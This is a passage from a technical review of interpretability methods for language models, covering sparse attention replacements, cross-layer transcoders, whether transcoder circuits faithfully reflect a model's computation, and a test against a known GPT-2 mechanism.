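Four directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 4, but if the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6, or 64% of the maximum. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They found this gap in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models.

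The unused dimensions also matter little to the model's predictions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers deleted the attention output and then restored its directions, starting with the strongest. Restoring 39.1% of the directions recovered more than 99% of the lost performance, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs. The researchers trace much of the effect to the matrix that writes the heads' results into the residual stream, and suggest that superposition contributes because the heads write into overlapping directions.

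A sparse dictionary usually starts with features that point in random directions. If the data barely varies along many of those directions, some features may never activate enough to be trained. Among existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead features, which Wang and colleagues define as features that never activate in 10 million tokens.

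One remedy for dead features is to initialise every feature within the directions in which the data varies most. Combined with an optimiser that updates only active features, this cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features. A similar change to Lorsa left fewer inactive units and improved its reconstruction.

The success of the remedy supports the explanation, but Wang and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is unresolved. Fewer dead features don't guarantee a better dictionary, since at the largest sizes another training method left fewer of them than the new starting directions alone but had worse reconstruction. For Lorsa, the remedy also starts each group of units from one original head's QK circuit. This could make the final units resemble the original heads more closely, which matters if the aim is to find jobs that several heads share.

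### Adding attention units to the graph

OpenMOSS combines Lorsa and transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs, and calls the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs based on this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced the feature in April 2026 in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, using the prompt about Dallas and Austin as their example.

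The graphs show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa units as triangles. Influence between positions has to pass through Lorsa units instead of being summed into a single edge, so the reader can see which units carried it and look up what else activates them.

If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ at position $s$, its contribution to unit $h$ at position $t$ is

$$A^h_{t,s}\,z_i\,(w^h_v \cdot d_i)$$

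Attribution through a Lorsa unit treats the attention weight as a constant, as it does for ordinary heads. For each unit, Neuronpedia lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. These lists play the same role as QK attribution, but they explain the patterns that Lorsa computes, which may not match those of the original heads.

Neuronpedia's description gives no figures for how accurately the replacement reproduces Qwen3-1.7B. This omission matters because whatever Lorsa misses in each attention layer is a new source of error, and these errors could build up across layers, as they did when Kamath and colleagues tried multitoken transcoders. The OpenMOSS researchers report clean circuits from a fully sparse version of a toy transformer, but that is weak evidence about a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

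### Making the model itself sparser

Sparse post-training avoids the need to approximate attention. Draye and colleagues use it to cut a model's attention connections to well under 1%. Using cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, they compared ten pruned attribution graphs from four kinds of task, including the name task and the task about later years. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended positions than the dense model, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Most attention components in the sparse model have no effect, and the time to compute each graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

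Draye and colleagues can also trace what caused a particular attention connection by measuring how other features in the graph affect its query and key. Such tracing is more practical when only a few connections matter. Ten graphs are a small sample, however, and results from GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models.

The graphs explain an altered model, which may not behave like the original. The main evidence that behaviour survives is that the prediction loss barely rose. In GPT-2, the increase corresponds to a drop of about 2% in the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token. But the loss averages over all kinds of text, so a rare behaviour could change a lot without affecting it much.

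Even identical outputs wouldn't show that the sparse and original models work the same way. A penalty on attention connections could remove redundant heads, such as those that support induction in GPT-2 small, and leave a simple circuit that the original model never relied on alone. A better test would be to find a circuit in the sparse model, change the matching heads in the original and check whether the same behaviour changes.

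### What each approach shows and costs

| Approach | What it makes visible | Main cost | What it leaves fixed or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | The layer and position where attention acts | Lower than for the other replacements, since it can train on single positions | Why heads attend where they do |
| Multitoken transcoder | What moves, and between which positions | Training on whole passages | Patterns come from the original model |
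| Lorsa with transcoders | What each unit carries, where it attends and which features contribute to its pattern | About eight times the parameters of each attention layer, plus the transcoders | Linear edges treat patterns as constant |
| Sparse post-training | The few heads and positions behind each edge | More training of the whole model, then transcoders for it | Whether the original works the same way |

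Making the connections between features sparse doesn't by itself solve the problem of attention patterns. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replacement model in which each feature connects to only a limited number of others. The replacement model still takes its attention patterns from the original model, which the post's author calls a deficiency.

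The source of the attention patterns matters most when an experimenter changes a feature. A multitoken transcoder can't compute how attention would respond, so the experimenter has to get new patterns from the original model or keep the old ones. Lorsa and a model after sparse post-training can both compute new patterns, so they could show recruited features that a graph with fixed patterns would miss. However, the original model might recruit different features.

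## How faithful are transcoder circuits to the model's own computation?

Sparse replacements for attention may respond to an intervention differently from the original model, and the same doubt applies to transcoders. A transcoder circuit can be faithful in three senses:

- It reproduces the model's output on a prompt.
- It predicts what happens when someone changes part of the model.
- It uses the same intermediate steps as the model.

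A circuit that reproduces the model's output may still fail to predict the effects of interventions. Even if it predicts many of those effects, it may reach the output through different steps than the model does.

### What an exact output proves

The local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output, because it adds an error term for whatever the transcoders miss. Suppose an MLP's true output is 10 and a badly trained transcoder predicts 3. The error term is then 7, which brings the total back to 10. With random features the total would still be 10, and the edges into each feature would still add up exactly. So the match is not evidence that the features correspond to steps in the model's computation.

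Running the transcoders without error terms is a meaningful test of faithfulness. In this test, the best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model agreed with the original model on half of the prompts. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, according to Ameisen and colleagues, compared with 21.7% for the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But even full agreement would not show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

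The error terms also make the local replacement model less accurate during interventions, because they stay constant while the real MLP's output changes. Suppose the true output is 10, the transcoder predicts 8 and the error is 2. If a patch halves the true output to 5 and the transcoder's prediction to 4, the local replacement model gives 4 + 2 = 6. It underestimates the patch's effect as a drop of 4 instead of 5, because the error term stays at 2 when the actual error is now 1.

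Reconstruction errors can make attention's contribution look larger or smaller than it is. If an MLP at an earlier position computes something that the transcoder misses, the heads carry that result forward from an error node. An analyst who ignores error nodes may see only the paths from tokens through the heads, and attribute the MLP's computation to attention. If the transcoder misses what an MLP computes by combining the outputs of several heads, the trace stops before it reaches those heads, and attention seems to contribute less than it did.

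### Do changes have the same effects in both models?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model more directly by making matching changes in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction, and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with a replacement that gets the size of the effect roughly right and its direction somewhat wrong.

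The discrepancies between predicted and actual intervention effects grow considerably over later layers. Predictions of the effects' direction get worse gradually, but predictions of their size can become badly wrong, especially with larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Larger CLTs also reproduce the original model's outputs more often, so choosing a CLT by its output accuracy could mean choosing one that predicts intervention effects less well.

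Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed, while in the original model they change with the residual stream.

The graphs do better at ranking connections. For pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature on the later one. A feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of deleting it better than its activation or direct edges did. Researchers can therefore use a graph to decide which features to test first, but should be more cautious about using it to predict the size of an effect.

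In Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, the graph correctly identified a pathway for the last digit, but a plausible explanation of what that pathway would do without one operand was wrong. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model gave the answer of 98 mentioned earlier, and it looked as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should produce an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

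Most of the checks in their case studies were also coarse. They usually changed several features at once and checked whether other features became more or less active. The graph makes much finer predictions, giving a number for every pair of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that these predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

The perturbation experiments keep attention patterns fixed, so agreement between the original model and its transcoder-based replacement is weak evidence about the QK circuit. Disagreement can also mislead when the graph's prediction is compared with a run of the original model in which attention patterns can change. The gap may come partly from those changes and partly from transcoder errors. Comparing two runs of the original model, one with frozen attention patterns and one with recomputed patterns, avoids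 attributing transcoder errors to attention.

### A transcoder that is accurate for the wrong reason

Even a readable transcoder that predicts an MLP's output almost perfectly on ordinary text can compute that output differently from the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through different steps. The risk is smaller for SAEs because they describe what a model represents, while transcoders describe how it computes.

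Olah's example is a small network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output depends on only one input. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these two features per input. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$. The transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

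$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

which detects the repeated list and produces the right answer for it in one step. The features for the first three inputs shifted so that they no longer activated on that list. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network hadn't.

The sparsity penalty favours the memorised solution because it needs only one active feature for $p$, while the faithful solution needs three. In Olah's experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether memorised features appeared.

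The difference appears when an input changes. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and the other features stay off. On $p$, the memorised feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 and gives the correct output of 1 in each of the first three places. If the first input falls to 0.5, the original network outputs 0.5, 1 and 1. The memorised feature's activation falls to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the transcoder outputs 0.5 in all three places. The transcoder wrongly makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

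If three attention heads had each delivered one of those three inputs, the original MLP would pass each input on separately, but the graph would show one MLP feature combining all three. The heads' work would therefore look like the MLP feature's computation.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, here the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each input on each output. In the toy example, the network's Jacobian for the first three inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's consists entirely of ones. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two matrices:

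$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Calculating this in full would take a great deal of compute, but comparing how the two matrices act on random vectors gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

Matching the Jacobian may not fix the problem in real models. A transcoder could learn features with large weights that barely activate, which would improve its slopes without making its mechanism more faithful. Olah also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable, because neurons that take part in several features add small slopes unrelated to the active feature. He describes the note as very preliminary. It proves that unfaithful transcoders are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are in language models.

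### Why a cross-layer transcoder might skip steps

Olah notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the model's own computation, because it replaces a single step and has to match the model's true activations after that step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms would have to be alike if their memory matched after every operation. This limit is weaker for a CLT, because its features can write to later layers without reading what the layers in between have computed.

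*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a Boolean toy model that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits. The toy model checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer compares the members of each pair, and its second layer combines the results. Given enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that detected whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders, by contrast, learned the second step.

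The training objective makes this shortcut attractive. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert\, a\right)$$

where $a$ is its activation and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ joins its decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. For small values, where tanh is nearly linear, the single feature costs half as much. For large values, tanh levels off near 1, so it costs about a quarter as much. Once an early feature is active, writing to another layer is therefore cheaper than activating a new feature there.

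A lookup table usually needs many more features than a calculation in steps, so the shortcut should be less likely when there are more possible inputs than the toy model's 16. Still, preliminary tests on language models are consistent with some skipping of steps. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs they built up steadily with depth.

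Per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also produce different explanations of the same prompt. Gemma-2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general, and reversing them at modest strength made the model predict "selling" instead. Reversing them had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph has no equivalent features and suggests that the model had simply memorised the phrase. The steering results favour the per-layer explanation, but the model's true circuit for this prompt is unknown, and the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps that the model doesn't use.

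Skipped steps can shift credit between attention and features. Suppose attention heads bring a word to the last position, one MLP works out its category, and a later MLP uses the category to choose the answer. If the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) leaves out the category, the graph shows the word's content going through the heads almost straight to the answer, so attention seems to contribute more than it does. Features can also get too much credit when text is predictable. An early feature may learn to write what a later MLP would produce only after a head had delivered some information, and the graph then credits the feature with a result that depended on attention.

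### The case for cross-layer transcoders

The strongest argument for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is that models often seem to repeat or strengthen the same feature over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven successive Copenhagen features in the graph built from per-layer transcoders. The CLT graph reduced them to features in layer 1. If all seven have the same function, the shorter path is easier to read and omits nothing important.

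A graph built from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is less fragile than a per-layer graph, which needs a matching feature at every layer, so one missing feature can stop researchers from tracing a path further back. CLTs also beat per-layer transcoders on all of Ameisen and colleagues' measures of output accuracy, feature interpretability and graph completeness. Ameisen and colleagues hope to reduce the risk of unfaithful mechanisms by training the CLT on varied text and making it match the MLP output at every layer, not only the model's final answer.

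But they also acknowledge that the Copenhagen example shows a disadvantage of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful.

Skipped steps can matter even when they don't lead to wrong predictions, contrary to another defence of these circuits. A circuit that gives the right output on every input may be good enough for predicting the model's behaviour, but not for intervening on it. In the Boolean model, deleting the second-layer neuron destroys the answer, although the CLT graph shows no active feature in that layer.

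An experimenter can tell repetition from a real sequence of steps by stopping one layer's output from reaching the next and checking whether the later result survives. Much of it should remain if both layers contribute the same feature independently, but it should disappear if the later layer needs the earlier result as an input. Researchers have also proposed penalising each layer's decoder separately, or limiting how many layers a feature can write to. One informal attempt at separate penalties on Qwen 3 models produced little change in how active features were spread across layers, so it is unclear whether a simple change to the objective would be enough.

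### Are transcoder features the model's own units?

Some transcoder features are "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions closely match those of a single MLP neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked whether a transcoder's other features reflect anything in the MLP. As Olah had suggested, they compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, flattening each into a vector and measuring the cosine similarity between the two.

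The full transcoder scored about 0.3 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. In late layers, the most active neurons, used without any training, did as well as or better than the full transcoder. The score measures only the response to very small changes, so the other features could still predict the response to larger ones, such as the removal of a whole concept.

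Features that reflect the model should also recur across transcoders trained from different random starts. In one training setup, only about 22,000 of a dictionary's 1 million features recurred, and nearly half of those were neuron features, which match single neurons. In smaller dictionaries, neuron features made up most of the recurring ones. But the result depends on the training method. With a different activation function, a dictionary of 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features, so most of the recurring features did not match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these other features are.

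Some features that don't match a neuron seem useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that also respond to other things, such as "transparent", other colours or the name "Ted". One transcoder has features whose strongest examples contain only "red". A weighted combination of four neurons approximates the decoder direction of one of these features with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder appears to separate a concept that the neurons mix with others.

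Addition provides a causal test. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 had decoders close to one of the neurons' and 24 were less closely aligned. They removed each group's contribution to the MLP output:

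| Features removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| 24 less aligned features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 features had no noticeable effect even at four times the normal strength, and Shabalin and Piotrowski take them to be artefacts of incomplete training. The last row makes this hard to accept. Once the 63 features are gone, removing the other 24 as well lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. They may partly back up the closely aligned features, or the model may have enough of a margin to absorb their loss while the others are intact. (The paper's main text gives 30.6% as the result for neuron features, but its appendix gives it for all 87.)

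An analyst who tested only the 24 features might conclude that these features do nothing and credit the heads that deliver the operands. More generally, if a feature's response doesn't match the MLP's, a strong edge from a head to that feature may misrepresent how the MLP uses the head's output. This problem is probably greater in early layers, where neuron features made up at most a third of the graph nodes in every transcoder tested.

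### Can neurons replace transcoder features?

If many features are close copies of neurons, researchers might not need transcoders to find circuits. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that in some settings, circuits built from neurons can be as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. A small circuit is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder has found the model's true units, since circuits built from other units can also be small.

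Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a method that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and corrects the result with a trained linear map. This method reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it led to next-token predictions closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

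Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders, but they didn't use a trained correction. Neurons were harder to interpret outside their strongest activations, and their graphs had lower replacement scores than those from one of the main public transcoder families when both used 10 to 100 units per token.

Using neurons instead of transcoder features would remove the risk that the transcoder has learned a computation the MLP never performs. It still wouldn't show what attention contributes, because a graph with frozen attention has that gap whichever units it uses.

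### Similar labels, different effects

A feature's label can be misleading even when the feature is real. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that activate on the same token when the model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature concerns green in numerical colour codes. When the question is about the code for green, suppressing this feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

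What distinguishes the two is the later features they connect to. To find these connections, the researchers weighted the fixed link between each pair of features by how strongly the features activate together. They then tested whether this information helps to predict which feature matters. They assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which suppressing only one would change the model's behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

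| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Later features helped only slightly, and ten groups are a small sample. The researchers chose the groups because their members looked alike, so the scores don't measure how often labels are misleading in an ordinary graph.

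These connections also cover only direct paths along the residual stream at one position. A feature that acts mainly through attention could have few meaningful connections on the list and still control the answer, so an analyst who relied on the list might wrongly dismiss it. Even if a feature's label is correct, the feature can fail to affect an answer because no head carries its content to the final position.

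A feature's label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder grew. A circuit for one prompt may therefore look like a general mechanism when the model uses other features for similar prompts.

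### A check against a known mechanism

The best test of a circuit-finding method is a task whose mechanism researchers already understand from other evidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the task of completing a date range with a later year, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had shown that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 small raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

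Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten leading outputs, then measured which years each one promoted across about 100 different starting years. These are some of the features they highlighted:

| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Years it promotes |
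|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear dependence | Above about 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments behind the original circuit. Goodfire regards this as support for the method, and several features broadly resemble the known neurons, but the mechanism looks different. The effect of the original neurons depends on the starting year, while the strongest CLT feature for the answer "18" promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It can promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Other features handle such narrow ranges that they look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison. Feature 402486 promotes smaller years, although it was the 14th most influential of 137.

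Feature 425104's behaviour on other prompts shows that it barely uses the starting year, but on the 1711 prompt alone it would seem to compare each possible answer with 11. A graph for one prompt could therefore suggest that a feature processes the year that attention delivered, when the dependence on that year comes from other features, from the errors or directly from the heads.

The differences don't prove that the CLT is unfaithful. The researchers chose features from a single prompt, which favours those that suit a starting year of 11, and many narrow features could together produce a correct comparison. They also measured only each feature's direct effect on the output, leaving out its effects through later features. They analysed only the final position and made no interventions, so their results can't show how the starting year reached the features. To test whether the CLT's features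 respond as the original neurons do, researchers could select features over many starting years, then swap the year's content as it passes through the attention heads.
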